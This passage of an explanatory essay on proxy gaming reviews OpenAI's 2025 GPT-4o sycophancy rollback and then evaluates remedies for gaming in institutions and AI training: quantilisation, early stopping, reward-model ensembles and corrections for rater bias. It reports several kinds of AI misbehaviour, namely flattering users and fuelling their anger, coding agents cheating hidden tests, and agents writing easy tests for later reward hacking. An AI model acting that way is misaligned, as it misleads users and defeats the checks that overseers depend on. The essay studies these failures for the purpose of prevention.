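The damage at OpenAI did not depend on anyone cheating. In April 2025 the company updated GPT‑4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

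OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

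The company called this an early assessment. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) conclude more firmly, from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

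Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, the small share of users who tried the model preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. Users who give flattery a thumbs-up are also likely to prefer a flattering model in a trial. The result showed that users liked the model, but not whether its advice was good for them.

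Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI states that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees described a clearer warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

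The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore a version from March, which took about 24 hours. That version was also sycophantic, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose recent improvements in maths, science and coding.

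OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality flaws, even when the A/B test results looked good.

### Sycophancy in later models

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that it was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

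Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a reason to favour answers that bring people back.

More recent evidence on sycophancy is mixed and mostly indirect. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that the flattery is as bad as ever. The reporter's own five informal tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the question. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), though a subpoena is not a finding of fault. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, describes OpenAI's growing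 emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong, but this is evidence only of the company's aims.

### What two failures can and cannot show

Both companies gave favourable numbers more weight than unfavourable judgement. Regional leaders at Wells Fargo and expert testers at OpenAI had noticed problems that the preferred metrics missed. This fits the laboratory finding that people give extra weight to information in numerical form, but neither case can confirm it, because Wells Fargo's leaders also dismissed unfavourable numbers and both companies had commercial reasons to prefer good news.

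OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update within days, whereas the misconduct at Wells Fargo continued from at least 2002 to 2016. This was partly because ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery and complained at once, while Wells Fargo's customers often did not know about the accounts in their names.

Hindsight makes the testers' warning look more decisive than it was. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that strange behaviour is common in new models and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals. Suppose testers feel uneasy about ten updates and only one would do harm. A report on that one alone would make their instincts look excellent, even though they were wrong about the other nine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, but its account omits how often testers had doubts about the others.

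These cases also can't show how often similar metrics do no harm, because people investigate companies after something goes wrong. Wells Fargo's investigators noted in 2004 that two other banks had greatly reduced such firings by revising their sales incentives. Those banks had a problem too, but it was apparently more manageable. To estimate how often sales targets cause serious harm, researchers would have to choose a group of banks before knowing which had a scandal.

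## Tests of the proposed remedies

After revising their sales incentives, two banks reportedly fired fewer employees for gaming them, but a before-and-after comparison of two banks cannot rule out other causes. Researchers have tested some remedies more carefully. An institution can change the measure, the stakes attached to it, the people who do the measuring or the way staff think about it. An AI developer can also limit how hard a model optimises the measure.

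### Changing the measure

Manheim argues for using several measures instead of one, with the example of a school whose score is half reading and half arithmetic. Science, art and sport don't count towards that score, and even a rough count of hours spent on art would give the school some reason to keep its art lessons. The extra measures need different weaknesses, however. Tests in ten subjects are no safer than tests in two if teachers can alter the answers to all of them, and the additional tests take more time away from lessons. Wells Fargo tracked funding and customer satisfaction as well as sales, and some employees faked all three. Using many measures may also make it harder for staff to tell what matters most.

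In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game and models confined to clearly defined areas such as legal work. This is an opinion article and tests neither remedy. A simple metric usually leaves more out, so the advice is most plausible for narrow tasks with few aims beyond the one measured.

An institution can also replace a bad measure with a better one. For example, researchers trained an algorithm to predict illness instead of health spending. The new algorithm was better at finding sick patients in past records, but the measure of illness it predicted was still a proxy.

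Exams keep their questions secret, so the best way for pupils to prepare is usually to learn the subject. Manheim expects secrecy to help where people understand the goal, but to become less effective as they see who gets rewarded, so it works best for a measure that changes after each use. Zhong and colleagues tested secrecy in *ImpossibleBench* by hiding the tests from coding agents. Cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks because they couldn't use the tests to find honest mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss, though an agent could still write code that fitted only those tests.

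Randomisation makes people unsure which part of their work will count. Suppose the teacher from the multitask example has ten hours to divide between basic skills and writing. At the end of the year, a coin toss decides which subject's hours the ministry will pay for. Ten hours on basic skills earn pay for either ten hours or none, an average of five. Five hours on each earn pay for five hours whatever the coin shows. The averages are equal, so a teacher who dislikes risk will split the time, which raises the value of the education from 0 to 25. A teacher who does not mind risk has no reason to split it. In 2018 Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed a more general model and found the same trade-off, that uncertain rewards reduce gaming but make employees bear more risk.

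The ministry could instead choose its measure after seeing the results, and ignore any number that schools had obviously gamed. Manheim warns that this can look unfair and lets officials favour whomever they like. To limit the danger, he suggests publishing the possible measures in advance and afterwards allowing only an outsider to change them, and only by dropping some or adjusting their weights. Staff still wait longer for feedback, so they learn less from it.

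Secrecy, random weights and late choices weaken the link between what people do and what they earn. That link also makes a reward seem fair and easy to understand, and teachers who do the same work may resent getting different pay because of chance. The law also sometimes requires public bodies to disclose how they judge people. Manheim supports these strategies with arguments and examples, not trials. He also recommends an easier precaution, "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how they would cheat a measure before they introduce it.

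### Lowering or reshaping the stakes

Removing a reward takes away the reason to game a measure, but it can also take away a reason to improve. In 2001 Wales stopped publishing school league tables, while England kept them. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared the two countries before and after the change, and reported in 2013 that Welsh schools had become markedly less effective, except those in the top quarter. They measured effectiveness by exam results, so part of the difference could be due to English schools continuing to game the exams when Welsh schools had less reason to.

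A smaller reward might keep the benefits with less gaming. In a randomised trial in India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested bonuses that averaged about 3% of a teacher's annual pay. They reported in 2011 that scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language after two years. Scores also rose in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, so teachers had not simply moved their effort to the rewarded subjects.

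But small bonuses do not guarantee this result. In a Kenyan trial that Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported in 2010, the prizes were worth at most 43% of a month's salary, or less than 4% of a year's. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on others, and teachers held more test-preparation sessions without coming to school more often. Roland Fryer found in 2013 that bonuses in New York City schools did not raise scores. The design of the test and the people who run it, who were independent staff in the Indian trial, may therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

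Manheim suggests using a metric to set a standard instead of rewarding every further increase, and expects salespeople with a target to be less likely to alienate customers. The Wells Fargo case counts against that example, because its staff had targets and feared missing them. A standard removes the reward for going far beyond it but concentrates pressure on results that just miss it, and these were the figures that New York's teachers and England's ambulance services adjusted. A standard probably works best when most people can reach it honestly. Manheim acknowledges that a limit can also become a target. After rules capped airline crews' hours, airlines tried to schedule them as close to the cap as possible.

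Under "pay for percentile", which Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed in 2012, the ministry compares each pupil with, say, 100 pupils in other schools who began the year at the same level, and pays the teacher according to how many of them the pupil outscores. Only the ranking counts, so the ministry can write a different test each year without putting old and new scores on the same scale. This makes last year's questions less useful for drilling. Because there is no cutoff, teachers can earn more from any pupil's progress and have less reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark.

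Trials of pay for percentile have had mixed results. Prashant Loyalka and colleagues randomly assigned bonus schemes to teachers in 216 schools in western China, and reported in 2019 that pay for percentile raised achievement more than simpler bonuses for average scores or average gains. In Tanzania, however, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper found that a bonus for reaching set levels of proficiency also raised scores broadly, was easier to run and gave better value for money. Pay for percentile also rewards one teacher at another's expense, and it does not stop cheating, because altering a pupil's answers raises the pupil's rank as easily as the score.

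### Changing who does the measuring

In 2011, New York State's schools stopped re-marking Regents exam papers that had narrowly failed, and New York City later stopped teachers from marking their own school's papers. Dee and colleagues found that the surplus of scores at the pass marks largely disappeared after these reforms. Although the reforms were not randomised, another cause is unlikely because the surplus had lasted for years until the rules changed.

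Central marking removes distortions that the markers introduce, but it does not stop teachers from drilling old questions. It also ended a form of leniency that had helped some pupils to graduate but had hurt others.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested independent measurement. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who reported on their pollution, and the auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues placed about half of 473 factories under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, so the reform improved the outcome as well as its measurement.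 Because the system introduced these changes together, the trial cannot show which mattered most.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish before anyone knows the findings. A psychologist then has much less to gain by removing two participants to reach significance. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

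If ordinary studies really succeed as often as registered reports, 44 times in 100, then about 54 of every 56 failures must go unpublished, or turn into successes during the analysis, to produce a published success rate of 96%. This assumes that both groups tested equally plausible ideas, but nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers who doubt a claim have good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication of a negative result. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, but this explains little of the gap between the two success rates, because those that tested new ideas still succeeded only 50% of the time. Researchers may also have used the format for riskier new ideas.

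The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* made a closer comparison, matching registered reports with ordinary papers by the same lead authors and from the same journals at around the same time. Reviewers rated the registered reports as more rigorous. Matching removes many differences between researchers, but not differences between the projects they chose for each format. Courtney Soderberg, one of the study's leaders, called the method the best available short of a randomised trial. *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* proposed such a trial in 2022.

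Preregistration, which does not necessarily come with a promise of publication, is also associated with a lower rate of significant results. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found significant results in 16% of preregistered parapsychology studies and 46.6% of others. If psychic effects do not exist, about 5% of tests should reach significance by chance. The rate for preregistered studies was much closer to 5% but still above it.

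A plan also helps only if researchers follow it. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* reports on a study that found brain-recording researchers had departed from their registered plans. Clayson, who worked on the study, suspects the cause is lack of time, not dishonesty, and says nobody really knows how much these departures affect the results. Registered reports suit only research that tests a hypothesis, and researchers must wait for reviewers before collecting data.

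### Changing how people see the measure

Remedies for surrogation try to keep the goal in people's minds, because independent markers cannot help a head teacher who sincerely believes that the score and learning are the same thing. Three worked in the laboratory experiments described earlier: paying managers on several measures, letting them choose the strategy, and using a flexible measurement system. A second measure may work partly by reminding managers that neither number is the strategy.

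Choi and colleagues concluded in 2013 that choosing the strategy appears to be necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong, because paying on several measures had already reduced surrogation in their 2012 experiments. The evidence for flexibility comes from one experiment on product innovation, in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, where the benefit depended on a fast-changing business environment.

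The experiments did not measure the organisational drawbacks of these remedies. If each branch of a bank chooses its own strategy, the bank may no longer have a common one, and flexible measures make branches harder to compare. The experiments also took place in a laboratory, so they cannot show whether the effect would last through years of bonuses and sales rankings.

### Making an AI system optimise less hard

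Optimising a proxy often improves the true goal at first and harms it later, so a developer could stop training before the harm begins. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial tasks, such as crossing a grid, for which they knew both the true reward and the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

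Their stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. As in Baker's model of bonuses, the angle is zero when both favour the same behaviour. Suppose that training is changing the agent's behaviour in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy. The goal could lie up to θ further away, so it might be getting worse once

φ + θ > 90°.

Training stops when the proxy is rising at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate for that amount of change in behaviour. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the fastest possible rate.

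The rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. It stops optimisation as soon as continuing might reduce the reward for any possible goal within the limit θ, even if continuing would increase the reward for most of them. In about four out of five experiments, the true reward would not have fallen even without the rule. And if the designer sets θ too low, the agent may do as much damage as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding such damage is essential.

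Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. The penalty also holds back good changes as well as bad ones. In the earlier chatbot example, raising the penalty strength β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut agreement with users' mistakes from 94% to 23%. If a useful habit also started at 10% and earned one point of reward, the same change would cut it from nearly 100% to 45%.

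When a developer picks the best of n answers, the simplest way to limit optimisation is to reduce n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real raters disagree. In that experiment, picking from more than 16 answers made the results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point at which quality peaks the hacking threshold. Its methods balance a high score against closeness to the model's usual answers. Developers can tune them to stop near the threshold, but need some reliable measurements of real quality to find it.

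Hedging has brought only modest benefits in robotics. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot-control models that choose among 75 candidates. The researchers hedged by choosing at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the highest score. Across 60 test cases, no single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the reward estimates more pessimistic, without retraining the reward model.

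Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether general limits on optimisation are worth the loss in performance. It describes limiting how far ahead training counts rewards as more promising. In ordinary training, a coding agent that writes its own tests can learn to write easy ones, because its later code will pass them. If training instead rewards each step only for its immediate results and an overseer's approval, the agent gains nothing from setting up a later cheat. The report cites a 2025 study by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which this method prevented such multi-step reward hacking. The method still depends on the overseer, who may approve a step that only looks sensible.

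### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. The system starts with a set of options that people trust as a whole, such as recorded human behaviour, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of taking the top option.

Suppose 1,000 recorded trading strategies include one that makes a huge profit by crashing the market. A system that maximises profit picks that strategy every time. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks at random from the 100 most profitable strategies, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a crash. In general, a quantiliser chooses any option at most 1/q times as often as the people it learned from did. If their behaviour caused an average hidden harm of k, the quantiliser causes at most k/q on average, or ten times as much in this example. A smaller q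 therefore allows a higher score but weakens the protection.

This guarantee assumes that the proxy leaves out harms but not benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to cases where the hidden benefits have a known limit. Without such a limit, the human behaviour may look acceptable only because a few options with great hidden benefits offset the harm from others. The quantiliser might then keep the harmful options and drop the beneficial ones. Carey proves that plain imitation offers the best guarantee in this case.

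Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned its proxy reward by leaning forwards, and the fully optimised version leaned until it fell over. In another, the system could raise its pinball score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The third rewarded a car for moving to the right when it should have headed for a finish line.

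Quantilisation beat full optimisation on all three tasks. It was clearly better than simply imitating human players only for the hopping robot, and only when q was 1%. On the other two tasks it did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests, since according to the abstract quantilisation outperformed the baselines. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so it did not predict where the method would work best. A quantiliser that learns from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings only approximates the one in the proofs, which may explain part of the difference.

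*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Like the heap, the set of options must be mostly sound for the method to work. Records of people's work may provide such a set for tasks they already do, but it is much less clear where a trusted set would come from for a task that nobody has done before.

### Averaging several reward models

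If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should score badly with the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at Google in *Helping or Herding?*, using groups of reward models called ensembles. For each of three model sizes, they trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial settings and the sample of text. They then trained each one five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size.

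The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but scored new answers differently. Given the same 16 answers, two models from different original training runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. When the averaged scores of five such models were used to select summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model rated the selected summaries above the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared an original training run and 85.3% for a single model. Ensembles therefore help most when their members come from different original training runs, but these ensembles also take the most computation to build. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that even less demanding ensembles often need extra computation to train or run.

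Some errors survived because every reward model in the ensemble shared them. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the chatbot's preference data, but about half of the chatbot's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them safer but less informative. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. A separate language model that had not seen those data still favoured the ensembles, but found more signs of reward hacking.

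Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding judges may not help. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of J judges has an error variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, a panel of five is only as good as 1.7 independent judges, and a panel of 100 is as good as 1.98. Adding more judges would never make the panel as good as two independent ones.

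A developer also cannot find a shared error by checking whether the judges disagree. If all the judges give lists half a point too much, their scores are the same as they would be if lists really were half a point better. The ministry had the same problem with the half-point advantage for one group of schools. Afrin and Shihab prove that only outside evidence or further assumptions can separate the two cases. Outside evidence can also mislead. If a developer treats one imperfect judge as the truth, that judge's random errors look like an error shared by all the others. Two outside checks with independent errors, such as an automatic test and a separate judge, avoid this problem.

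*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that when a model is trained with n unbiased reward models, its quality falls short of the best achievable by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, training still converges, but on a model that satisfies the bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of language models judged another model's answers to school maths problems, and their judgements supplied the reward for training. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Using a panel made the reward smoother but did not prevent this collapse.

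### Correcting for what raters like

If developers know which feature raters overvalue, they can try to subtract its effect. Yann Dubois and colleagues did this in 2024 for the AI judge that preferred long answers. They estimated how much length differences changed the judge's choices, then calculated what the result would have been for answers of equal length. The correction cut the gap between GPT-4's win rates with short and long answers from about 41 percentage points to about 10. But correcting a ranking is easier than correcting a reward during training, because the model can learn to exploit other features. In the experiments on direct training, a correction for length did not stop over-optimisation.

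The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy would ideally vary by prompt. Since that is impractical at scale, they also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though this average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes 10% of the time before training, β is 0.1, and there is a half-point bonus for agreement on only half the prompts. A single penalty of about 0.42 keeps the average at 10%, but agreement doubles to about 20% on the prompts with the bonus and falls to about 0.2% on the others.

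Shapira and colleagues suggest that a language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the chatbot's internal activity could detect agreement. They think reducing sycophancy would be fairly straightforward with a reliable detector. They leave open whether their minimal penalty would preserve more of the other benefits of preference training than cruder corrections.

### The remedies compared

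| Remedy | Bias or distortion it addresses | Strength of evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures | Neglect of unmeasured work, surrogation | Laboratory experiments on surrogation | People can game all the measures in the same way |
| A better label | Label bias | Strong on past records, but not tested on patients' health | The new label is also a proxy |
| Secrecy | Gaming | Experiments on coding agents, otherwise mainly argument | Secrets wear off, and hiding tests also hinders honest work |
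| Random weights, or choosing the measure afterwards | Gaming, neglect of unmeasured work | Mathematical models and argument | Rewards seem arbitrary, and officials may favour their friends |
| Weaker stakes | Gaming | Trials and a comparison of two countries, with mixed results | Improvement may stop too |
| Pay for percentile | Drilling, focus on pupils near a pass mark | Randomised trials with mixed results | A simpler bonus gave better value in Tanzania |
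| Independent measurers | Selective marking, false reports | Strong: a randomised trial and the Regents reforms | Drilling continues |
| Registered reports | Selective reporting, confirmation bias | A large difference, but not randomised | Researchers depart from their plans |
| Choosing the strategy, or flexible measurement | Surrogation | Laboratory experiments | Flexibility helped only in some conditions |
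| Early stopping and stronger penalties | Over-optimisation | Proofs and small simulations for early stopping, language-model experiments for penalties | Useful improvement is lost |
| Hedged selection and quantilisation | Over-optimisation | Proofs and a few simulated tasks | Quantilisation did worse than imitation on two of three tasks |
| Reward-model ensembles | Errors of individual reward models | Repeated experiments | Shared errors survive |
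| Corrections for rater bias | Preference for length or agreement | Good for length in rankings, limited for agreement | Models exploit other features or the detector's mistakes |
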